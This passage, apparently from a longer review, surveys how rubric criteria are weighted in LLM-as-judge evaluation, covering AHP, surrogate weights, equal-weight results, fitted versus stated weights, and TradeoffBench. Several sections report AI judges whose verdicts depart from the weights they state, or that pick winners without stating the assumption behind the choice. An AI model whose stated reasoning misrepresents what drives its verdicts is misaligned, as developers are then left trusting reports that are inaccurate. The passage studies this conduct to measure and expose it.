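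Making all the gaps equal, the obvious remedy, can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to shift and stretch each criterion's scores until unmet cases averaged 0 and met cases averaged 1. They then checked how often the total scores ranked a whole group of responses correctly, by the number of criteria each response really met. With Mistral-7B's continuous scores, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

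The remedy fails because a judge's scores also vary around their averages. The score of response $y$ on criterion $i$ is

$$s_i(y)=a_i+\Delta_i\,m_i(y)+e_i(y)$$

where $m_i(y)$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if not, $a_i$ is the average score of unmet cases, and $e_i(y)$ is the error on this particular response. Subtracting $a_i$ and dividing by $\Delta_i$ leaves $m_i(y)+e_i(y)/\Delta_i$. The gaps are now equal, but the errors have grown most where the gap was small. In the example above, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5 on accuracy and only 0.11 on style. A small gap often means that the judge can hardly tell met from unmet, and before the correction it also limited how much damage the judge's errors could do.

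Unequal gaps do cause mistakes. The raw scores ranked a pair of responses correctly 99.00% of the time when the gaps favoured the better response, but only 86.44% of the time when they favoured the worse one. Removing the unequal gaps, however, introduced more errors than it corrected. The same happened with a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which fell from 84.89% to 79.14% on PointRubric and from 36.99% to 21.95% on a dataset with 16 criteria per prompt. The researchers estimated each gap from the few responses to a single prompt, so some of the smallest gaps were probably due to chance, and a correction based on more data might do less harm.

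Their own method leaves the gaps alone and limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, a program splits all the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.22% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and to 42.12% for Qwen3.6-27B on the harder dataset. The limited scores also worked better as a training reward. Mistral-7B scored 43.32 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.83 after training on the raw scores, and 52.24 after training on the limited ones.

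Correct weights did not reliably help in these experiments. PointRubric gives hard requirements a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. In a further test, Fan and colleagues used those weights to define the right order. Applying the same weights to the judge's scores worked better than equal weights in four of ten settings, worse in four and the same in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples beat equal weights in nine of the ten, perhaps because they can offset some of the unequal gaps.

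### Shortcuts

Swing questions take time, and developers who use a new rubric for every prompt would have to ask a great many. Most systems therefore instead use equal weights, numbers stated by a model, or importance classes like those of Gunjal and colleagues. Classes lose fine distinctions, but the model no longer has to produce exact numbers, which it tends to do inconsistently.

Decision analysts have another shortcut, which needs only a ranking of the criteria. A formula turns the ranking into "surrogate" weights. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys about five decades of such formulas. These are the weights that some of them give to three criteria:

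| Formula | Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Ignore the ranking | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rank sum | 3, 2 and 1, divided by their total | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Rank reciprocal | 1, 1/2 and 1/3, divided by their total | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Sum reciprocal | 1 + 1, 2/3 + 1/2 and 1/3 + 1/3, divided by their total | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Rank order centroid | The average of all weights that fit the ranking | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

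Researchers usually compare the formulas by simulation. They generate "true" weights at random and count how often the surrogate weights pick the same best option as the true ones. Danielson cites a 1996 comparison in which the centroid did better than equal weights, rank sum and rank reciprocal. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) found sum reciprocal more robust in newer simulations. A version that also accounts for how far apart the ranks are did better still.

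The outcome depends on how the simulation generates the true weights. If all weights that fit the ranking are equally likely, the centroid has an advantage because it is their average. The formulas also need the criteria ranked by swing, which may differ from their order of general importance.

### Comparing criteria two at a time

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria, which are easier to judge than all the weights at once. For each pair, a person says which criterion is more important and by what ratio, from 1 to 9. *Not All Criteria Matter* simplifies this for language models. The model only outputs which criterion is more important, or that neither is, and a program assigns the same fixed ratio to every pair in which one is more important.

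With a ratio of 2 and the order 1 over 2 over 3, the comparisons form this table, in which each entry states how many times the row's criterion outweighs the column's:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\ \tfrac12&1&2\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the solution $w$ of $Aw=\lambda_{\max}w$ whose entries add up to 1, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table $A$. Here the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 3.054.

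If the comparisons fitted together perfectly, $\lambda_{\max}$ would equal the number of criteria, $K$. The consistency ratio measures the excess and compares it with what random tables produce:

$$CR=\frac{(\lambda_{\max}-K)/(K-1)}{RI_K}$$

$RI_K$ is the average value of the numerator over random tables of the same size, about 0.58 for three criteria, so the ratio is 0.027/0.58, or about 0.05. It is not zero because the comparisons are inconsistent. Criterion 1 is twice criterion 2, and criterion 2 is twice criterion 3, so criterion 1 should be four times criterion 3, but with the fixed ratio it is only twice.

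Now suppose the model prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Each row of the table then adds up to 3.5, so the three weights are equal and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.5. The consistency ratio is 0.25/0.58, about 0.43, which is far above the usual limit of 0.1. The weights are equal because the model's preferences contradict each other, and only the high ratio shows this.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, the model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, and a criterion wins only if the model picks it both times. If the consistency ratio is above a threshold, the model repeats all the comparisons once, this time with its earlier answers and reasons provided. A rubric with seven criteria takes 42 calls per round, but the weights can be reused for every response to the same prompt.

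### How much better weights help

The paper compares these weights with others on six benchmarks of paired responses. All the methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts on whether each response met them, so only the weights differed. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the response labelled better got the higher score, with ties counting as half.

| Benchmark | Equal | Stated directly | Importance classes | Pairwise |
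|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

Directly stated weights were hardly better than equal weights, and they were worse on RM-Chat and Chat-Hard. Pairwise weights did best everywhere. On average, they beat equal weights by 2.6 points and importance classes by 1.1.

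The researchers chose the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which probably makes their method look slightly better than it is. On Chat-Hard, its lead over importance classes is only 0.002. But the choice of ratio can't explain the whole advantage, because the method beat the strongest rival on average across four benchmarks at every ratio they tried from 2 upwards.

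When the model compared all the pairs in a single call instead of one pair at a time, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights. Revisiting inconsistent comparisons made no difference on JudgeBench but added 1.4 points on Chat-Hard.

The gains carried over to training. Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights, and 23.5% after training with pairwise weights. GPT-4.1 both supplied the weights and judged these comparisons, so some of the difference may reflect its own preferences.

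Weights still matter less than the criteria and the verdicts on them. Pairwise weights added 2.4 points on RubricBench, whereas replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones added 22 to 28. With equal weights, switching the model that checked the criteria from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini-3.5-Flash raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 0.589 to 0.802. Models also wrote the rubrics for four of the six benchmarks, so good weights may help there partly by playing down criteria that should not be in the list.

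### When equal weights are good enough

Psychologists already knew in the 1970s that equal weights can predict well. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study that used a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college to predict professors' ratings of 111 graduate students. The sum of the three with equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. When weights were fitted to half of the students and applied to others, the correlation was only 0.38. The correlation for the admissions committee's own judgement was 0.19, though that figure is based on just 23 students.

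Fitted weights did worse than equal weights because they also fit the random noise in a small sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal ones. Wainer had similarly concluded in 1976 that equal weights are rarely much worse than fitted weights and often better.

The result depends on conditions that a self-proposed rubric may not meet. Dawes's predictors were standardised, so equal weights gave one standard deviation of test score the same value as one standard deviation of grades. Raw yes-or-no scores have no such common unit. Their standard deviation is 0.5 for a criterion that half of the responses meet and 0.22 for one that 95% meet.

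A higher value on each predictor must also mean a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. Dawes relied on experts to choose such predictors, and argued that experts are much better at picking the right information than at combining it. A rubric with criteria that favour the worse response fails this condition regardless of its weights.

*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) points out that, even with good criteria, weights affect which of two responses ranks higher only when each beats the other on at least one criterion. If one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on some, any positive weights rank it higher.

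McClelland shows that when two standardised criteria are not negatively correlated, an equally weighted score has a correlation of at least 0.71 with the true value. But among options that no other option beats outright, a gain on one criterion usually comes with a loss on the other. In a typical case, the correlation between the criteria is −0.93. With that correlation and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variation in true value, and once the larger true weight exceeds 0.58, ignoring the other criterion is better than weighting the two equally.

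X and Y are an example of this, as are the answers about Canberra. Equal weights probably do little harm on prompts where the better responses are better at nearly everything, but they can go badly wrong where a policy has to give up one merit for another, such as completeness for brevity.

### Consistent comparisons can be wrong

A low consistency ratio shows only that the comparisons agree with one another. If a model ranks friendliness over clear organisation, and clear organisation over naming the right city, the ratio is still about 0.05. A model that calls every pair equal gets a perfect 0. A model that always picks the criterion it reads first also gets 0 under the rules in *Not All Criteria Matter*, because its answers disagree when the order of a pair is swapped, and the program records a tie.

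A program can even make a model's comparisons consistent after the model has made them. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) accept a consistency ratio of up to 0.15. If the ratio is higher, a program changes the comparisons that fit worst with the others, and the model starts again only if this fails.

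On JudgeBench, a version of their method that treats each ratio as a range raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b to 75.35%, from 69.83% when it simply scored each response. The strongest judge they tested, Qwen3.5-35B, did slightly better without the method, with 87.38% accuracy compared with 85.47% to 87.19% when using it. These comparisons test the whole procedure, including the criteria, so they can't isolate the effect of the weights.

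People also find consistency hard. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of law students to write and compare criteria for legal questions, then had to discard 12 of the 20 sets as invalid or inconsistent. When the researchers led models through the same process, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, while Mistral and Llama 3 got worse.

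Even a perfectly consistent model may be answering the wrong question, because "Which criterion is more important?" doesn't specify a swing, so each person or model has to imagine one. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) found that AHP weights and directly stated ratios responded significantly less to changes in range than swing and trade-off weights did.

The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* is more precise than the bare question because it includes the instruction that "failing a more important criterion must cost more credit". This defines the swing as the step from failing a criterion to meeting it, but leaves open how badly a response fails, and the model is also told not to guess at the candidate answers. A swing question for the Canberra rubric would describe both failures, as in "Is it worse for an answer to say Sydney or to be curt?" A judge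 that has read some responses could describe the failures that occur in them.

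## Whether judges apply the weights they state

A judge can write down sensible weights and then ignore them. This can happen only under holistic aggregation, where the judge gives the overall verdict itself, because under additive aggregation a program applies the weights.

Stated weights are the ones a judge gives when someone asks for them. Fitted weights are the ones that best reproduce its verdicts. To find them, a researcher collects many overall verdicts, together with the judge's scores on each criterion, and works backwards. For a judge that compares two responses, the usual method is logistic regression:

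$$\Pr(\text{first response wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i d_i)}}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the first response is better on criterion $i$, −1 if the second is better and 0 if they are equal. The constant $b$ accounts for any general tendency to pick the first response.

Suppose a judge states weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for style. When one response is better on both, the judge picks it 90% of the time. When one is more accurate and the other has better style, it picks the more accurate one only 40% of the time. With $b=0$, the fitted weights must add up to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the accuracy weight minus the style weight must equal ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The fitted weights are therefore 0.90 for accuracy and 1.30 for style, which become 0.41 and 0.59 when scaled to add up to 1. The judge's choices give style more weight than accuracy, contrary to its stated weights.

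### What people know about their own weights

Psychologists have made this comparison with people for more than fifty years. In a typical study, people judge a series of cases described by several cues, such as a patient's symptoms, and then divide 100 points among the cues to show how much each one counted. The points often differ a good deal from the regression weights. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) calls this lack of insight a widely accepted finding and cites several reviews, the earliest being *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971). People also tend to report using more cues than the regression detects.

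Some of that second gap comes from the statistics. Researchers usually counted a cue as used only if its weight was statistically significant, and significance depends on the number of cases. Beckstead's clearest example is a 1978 study of seven livestock experts who rated breeding pigs. They seemed to use 10.1 cues on average when they rated 128 written descriptions, but 0.9 when they made 16 ratings from photographs. Many cues were more strongly related to the ratings made from photographs, but 16 ratings were too few for those relationships to reach significance.

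Newer work finds that people know much more about their weights than the older studies suggested. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between people's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding participants who had relied on a single attribute lowered these correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

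Morris and colleagues attribute part of the older result to the assumption that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute they cared about most. A regression that assumes a weighted sum can estimate the wrong weights for people who use shortcuts, which makes their accurate reports look mistaken. It could also make an AI judge's accurate reports look mistaken.

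### When fitted weights become unstable

Fitted weights are also unreliable when the criteria tend to rise and fall together. Beckstead sets out the standard error of a weight in ordinary linear regression, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of cases to another:

$$SE(w_i)=\frac{sd_Y}{sd_i}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_Y^2}{(m-k-1)(1-R_i^2)}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases, $k$ is the number of criteria, and $sd_Y$ and $sd_i$ are the standard deviations of the verdicts and of criterion $i$. $R_Y^2$ is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the criteria explain, and $R_i^2$ is the share of the variation in criterion $i$ that the other criteria predict. If the other criteria predict 90% of the variation in criterion $i$, the standard error of its estimated weight is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large as if it were unrelated to them. Offsetting that takes roughly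 ten times as many cases. Overlap among criteria also inflates standard errors in logistic regression.

In the Canberra rubric, every response a researcher collects might get the same score on C3 (clearly organised) as on C4 (easy to follow). Weights of 0.2 and 0.2 would then fit the verdicts exactly as well as 0.4 and 0, or 0.6 and −0.2. If the judge had stated 0.3 and 0.1, the researcher couldn't tell from these verdicts whether it had applied those weights, but could still estimate the combined weight as 0.4.

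The regression can also credit the wrong criterion. A judge that favors length alone will seem to value completeness if longer responses are usually more complete. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a general problem with learning preferences from choices, since options usually differ in many ways at once. Their method describes the inferred preferences in plain language so that people can correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, each with about 450 people, those corrections made predictions of further choices more accurate.

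*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) shows how unstable fitted weights can be when people rate AI responses. The reasons people reported were fairly consistent between random halves of the data, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, but the weights fitted for each person were hardly reproducible. Even in simulated data where people did differ in their weights, the fitted weights from the two halves had a correlation of at most 0.044. So when a stated weight and a fitted weight disagree, the fitted one may be wrong.

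### How well models report what drives their choices

Language models have some knowledge of how they weigh attributes when making choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using particular weights, then asked them how much each attribute counted. The correlation between the reported weights and those that guided the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed these weights from general knowledge, because training had only just instilled them. Further training on examples of accurate reports improved the correlation.

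In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied models without such training. Each problem offered two drugs, two policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute. The model chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones.

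The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, averaged over four model families with and without extended reasoning. The attribute the model named had the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. This agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extended reasoning.

Some of that mismatch comes from the regression. Freedman and Toni define the main attribute by the option the regression predicts, but the model picked the other option in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, the attribute it named would rarely match. If it never did, agreement in the remaining cases would be about 76%. However, at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, so a model could often match the main attribute by naming one of those at random.

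In these experiments, models chose drugs and software without a rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to rubric-based judging with a measure called schematic adherence. A judge scores each response on every criterion and gives an overall verdict. A regression then measures how much of the variation in the verdicts the criterion scores can explain. The regression can use any weights, and a second version allows for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, the explained share ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini.

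At 10%, no set of weights comes close to reproducing the verdicts, so the judge can't have been applying its stated weights to those scores. The paper attributes the unexplained part to influences outside the rubric, but some of it may be randomness. A judge that gives a different verdict each time it reads the same response would also get a low figure.

### Judges that see the same qualities and pick different winners

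*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest study of fitted weights in AI judges. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and had 21 judges pick the better response in each pair. The judges also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. A separate call for each attribute asked only which response had more of it. The researchers repeated every comparison with the responses in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

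Judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they picked different winners. These figures exclude the two smallest judges, which chose whichever response appeared second about 80% of the time. One pair of home-workout plans split the remaining 19 judges 8 to 11. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful, so they apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

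The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates how often the judges agree, because it counts only the 22% of comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. With a single reading of each comparison, agreement between judges that picked different winners falls to 69.5%. Overall verdicts were not filtered this way, because the judges gave them in only one order. Across all pairs, with single readings for both, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%).

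Agreement was also lowest on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges that picked different winners agreed 96.2% of the time on which response was wordier, but only 66.4% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.3% on which was more factually accurate. Many disagreements about the winner may therefore come from disagreements about the facts.

Still, the fitted weights differ too much for that to be the whole explanation. When Cao and colleagues split the data in half and fitted each judge's weights to both halves, the two sets agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between different judges was 0.609, but it would have been 0.944 if all the judges had shared one set of weights and differed only through estimation error. The differences remained when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with the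 majority view and refitted the weights. Gemma-4-31B then weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

Cao and colleagues note that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. The weights predict about 82% of a judge's verdicts, so other influences may also affect them. The attributes detail level, depth and explanatory depth overlap heavily. The regression penalises large weights, which helps keep the weights of overlapping attributes from becoming extreme, but the division of credit among those attributes then depends partly on the penalty.

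Weights this stable also required a very large sample. Within a single source, the correlation between weights fitted to two halves of the data ranged from 0.78 on MT-Bench to 0.19 on IF-RewardBench, the second-smallest source, with 807 pairs. Fitting 87 weights to a few hundred verdicts will probably produce mostly noise.

### Adding up or judging as a whole

Gunjal and colleagues trained a stronger policy with holistic scores than with fixed weighted sums, although the sums look safer if judges don't reliably follow weights. They found that weighted sums are easier to interpret but "can be brittle" and are hard to tune, and they leave the choice between the two methods to developers.

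That result doesn't show that the holistic judge applied the weights it was given. It received only the importance labels, while the additive version used the hand-set numbers. A judge that ignored the labels could have won if its own weighting of the criteria was better than those numbers. A rating out of ten can also give partial credit for nearly meeting a criterion, which a yes-or-no verdict can't.

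In a later test, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but replaced its verdict with a weighted sum of them. They fitted the 87 weights to the reference labels in three quarters of the data from each source. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, with gains for all 21 judges. The comparisons evidently captured useful differences that the verdicts did not reflect well.

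Part of the gain comes from learning which responses each source's labels favour. Picking the wordier response matches the label 79% of the time in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. Separate weights for each source can therefore improve agreement with the labels without making the judge better at recognising a good answer. On RM-Bench, the labels followed style so closely that several judges reached almost perfect agreement. Excluding RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

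For four judges, the researchers then used the six attributes with the largest weights in two ways. One version listed them as criteria in the judge's prompt and asked for an overall verdict. The other had the judge make a separate comparison on each attribute, then added up the results using fitted weights. The table gives agreement with the labels, in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Six criteria, holistic | Six criteria, additive |
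|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 66.83 | 68.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 68.14 | 70.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 73.33 | 73.26 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 68.07 | 70.69 |

The additive version won clearly on three judges and tied on the strongest. It had a large advantage because its weights came from thousands of labelled pairs, while the prompt only named the criteria. A judge that writes its own rubric for a new prompt has no such labels for setting the weights. With just 32 labelled pairs per source, additive scoring made two of the four judges slightly worse than they were with no rubric, even though it used all 87 attributes.

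Naming the criteria did not directly set their weights either. Cao and colleagues refitted each judge's weights after it received the rubric and compared them with the weights that best matched the labels. For Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity fell from 58.9% to 54.2%, even though its accuracy rose. Similarity rose for the other three judges, but to no more than about 74%. For all four judges, attribute comparisons also predicted the new verdicts less well than the old ones. The judges may have interpreted the attributes differently after reading the rubric, which the fixed comparisons could not reflect. The prompt gave no numerical weights, so this experiment can't show how closely a judge would follow them.

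### Rubrics that leave the trade-off open

Many rubrics list criteria and don't specify what should happen when they conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, ask which verdicts such a rubric supports. They consider the set $\mathcal{W}$ of all weightings that the rubric permits. For responses A and B, the difference in score under a weighting $w$ is

$$D(w)=\sum_i w_i\,(s_i(A)-s_i(B))$$

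The rubric supports a verdict for A if $D(w)$ is above zero for every $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$, and for B if it is always below zero. Otherwise it supports neither verdict, even if the judge scores every criterion perfectly.

In the Canberra example, A meets C1 and C2, B meets the other three criteria, and the weights add up to 1. A's score minus B's is therefore $w_1+w_2-(w_3+w_4+w_5)$, so A wins only if C1 and C2 together weigh more than half. If the rubric permits any weights, it doesn't support a win for either answer.

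With the added instruction "naming the right city matters most", either answer can still win. Weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for C1 to C5 follow that instruction, since C1 (naming the right city) has the largest weight. But B meets C3, C4 and C5, so it wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the instruction instead requires C1 to outweigh C3, C4 and C5 combined, A always wins, and nobody has to choose exact numbers.

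Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge picks a winner in an open case without stating the extra assumption the verdict needs. They built the TradeoffBench benchmark to detect it. Its tasks are simple, such as sums and unit conversions, and the five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. Of the 4,200 response pairs, 1,345 are conflicts, in which each response is better on at least one criterion.

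In the main test, the judges received a correct list of which response was better on each criterion, instead of the responses themselves, and a rule for using it. They were to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to answer "underdetermined" if the criteria favored different responses. The rule explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

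Six open models, with reasoning disabled, made no mistakes on pairs without a conflict. On pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two responses to see which of these choices were stable. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same in both orders, and all of them favoured the response that was better on more criteria. Choosing that way is the banned majority rule, which gives the same result as weighting the criteria equally.

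Most of GLM-4-9B's unsupported choices came from the order of the responses instead. In 766 conflicts, it picked the same position after the two responses were swapped, which meant choosing a different response. Only 176 of its choices favored the same response in both orders, and none of Mistral-Small-24B's did. An unsupported verdict therefore doesn't always reveal a hidden set of weights.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning enabled on every possible combination of results for the five criteria. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicting results. They also always picked a winner when one existed, so they were not simply declining to decide.

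A more realistic test gave GPT-6.1-sol the full responses for 200 conflicts, each shown in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. With the explicit rule, the model never picked a winner. When the rubric left the trade-off open, it picked one in 176 presentations, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption behind its choice. The output format also differed between the two conditions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

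A judge that scores the responses itself can follow the rule and still reach the wrong result. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on 23 pairs of open-ended responses for which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Even under the explicit rule, the model picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In all 16, its scores showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that the four people would have disputed.

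Developers can settle more cases by declaring a range for each weight. In a dataset of human ratings on four criteria, Pan and colleagues let each weight range from 0.2 to 0.4. Any three criteria then outweigh the fourth, because their weights total at least 0.6. This decided 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons. These extra verdicts disagreed with the rater's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where the criteria did not conflict.

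### The test that is missing

No published experiment appears to have asked a judge to weight its own criteria and then give a holistic verdict, and checked whether the verdict matched the weights. The experiments on choices include stated weights but no rubric. JudgeProfile uses holistic verdicts without stated weights, and TradeoffBench forbids weights in its main test.

RM-R1's output could be used for such a test, because the model writes a weighted rubric before it picks a winner. A researcher could have a judge score both responses on each of RM-R1's criteria, add up the scores using the stated weights, and count how often the total favours the response RM-R1 rejected. Fitting weights to RM-R1's verdicts would be harder, because each prompt has its own rubric and a regression needs many verdicts on the same criteria.

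A match between a judge's stated weights and its verdict would be weak evidence that it applied them, since it could pick a winner first and then write weights to suit. Changing the weights would be more informative. Suppose a judge writes weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for style, and someone swaps the two numbers in its text before letting it continue. When accuracy favours one response and style the other, a judge that applies its weights should often switch its verdict, while one that had already decided would keep it.

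### When a judge should depart from its rubric

One argument for holistic judging is that judges should ignore some rubrics. With equal weights, the Canberra rubric scores the answer "Sydney" higher, and a judge that picks Answer A anyway is right. This may be one reason Gunjal and colleagues trained the better policy with holistic scores.

The reply is most convincing when the rubric lacks a criterion, such as one that covers the false harbour in Answer D. Cao and colleagues also found that, for three of four judges, training the judge on all the labelled data worked better than additive scoring with fitted weights. Good verdicts may therefore depend on more than a fixed weighted sum can express.

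Changing the weights from case to case is harder to justify when the judge sees nothing new and is only weighing the same criteria differently. People are bad at this. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that linear models predict outcomes better than human judges do, even when the models are fitted to the judges' own past decisions. Such a model applies the judge's own weights the same way every time. The finding covers outcomes and predictors that researchers can code as numbers. AI judges may be more consistent than people, or less.

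The judge's own standard may also be worse than the rubric's. Judges in RubricBench did far better with human criteria than with their own. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) finds that the choice of rubric affects the results more than the choice of judge. When models reviewed and revised a rubric, it drifted towards the reviewing model's own standard, with three models on three datasets. A judge that silently departs from a rubric could have the same effect but leave no revised text to read.

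However, judges can say when they depart from their stated weights. When GPT-6.1-sol's own scores for open-ended responses conflicted and it still picked a winner, it stated the assumption behind its choice in 29 of 36 cases. A judge that prefers Answer A could likewise write that getting the city right outweighs organisation, clarity and friendliness combined. A developer can check that statement, and a program can apply it to every other response to the prompt.

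## When the value of one criterion depends on another

A judge can state its weights honestly, apply them exactly and still rank answers wrongly, because no set of weights can represent some preferences. In the Canberra rubric, a detailed reason for the choice (C2) improves an answer that names Canberra (C1). An answer that names Sydney would have to invent a reason, which would make it worse for the user, but a weighted sum gives both answers the same credit for C2.

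### Preferential independence

Preferential independence rules such cases out. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines it for a group $J$ of criteria, which may contain only one. Hold all the other criteria at fixed levels $z$ and compare two sets of levels on the group, $x_J$ and $y_J$. The group is preferentially independent of the rest if the comparison comes out the same at every $z$:

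$$(x_J,z)\succsim(y_J,z)\ \text{for some } z\quad\Rightarrow\quad(x_J,z')\succsim(y_J,z')\ \text{for all } z'$$

The symbol $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The criteria are mutually preferentially independent if every possible group passes.

Even when a user's preference on each criterion doesn't depend on the others, the trade-offs between criteria can. Suppose a user always likes a detailed reason and always likes a friendly tone. If the answer says Canberra, the user would give up the friendly tone to keep the reason, but if it says Sydney, they would give up the reason to keep the friendly tone. With $w_2$ as the weight on the reason and $w_5$ as the weight on tone, the first preference requires $w_2>w_5$ and the second requires $w_5>w_2$, so no fixed weights can fit both.

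*Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2003) gives everyday examples. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the dish. Someone who prefers pizza to steak today may not want pizza again tomorrow. Many decision analysts blame such cases on badly chosen criteria, and in the pizza example would add variety as a separate criterion.

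### When a sum can represent preferences

Any additive score requires mutual preferential independence, because criteria on which two responses are equal add the same amount to both totals and cancel out. The condition is often sufficient too, as the economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. A 1976 textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa explains the result for practitioners.

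In the version that Bouyssou and Pirlot give, at least three criteria must matter, meaning that a change in each can make an option better or worse. Preferences must also be complete and transitive. Given two technical conditions, there are then functions $v_i$ such that

$$x\succsim y\iff\sum_i v_i(x_i)\ge\sum_i v_i(y_i)$$

if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. In a rubric, $v_i(x_i)$ is $w_i s_i$.

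One technical condition, solvability, requires that if an option beats a rival at one level of a criterion and loses to it at another, the two tie at some level in between. The other, the Archimedean condition, requires that enough small improvements of equal value on a criterion add up to more than any larger improvement.

With only two criteria, independence is a much weaker requirement, because there is no third criterion that could change how they trade off. Preferences then also have to satisfy the Thomsen condition:

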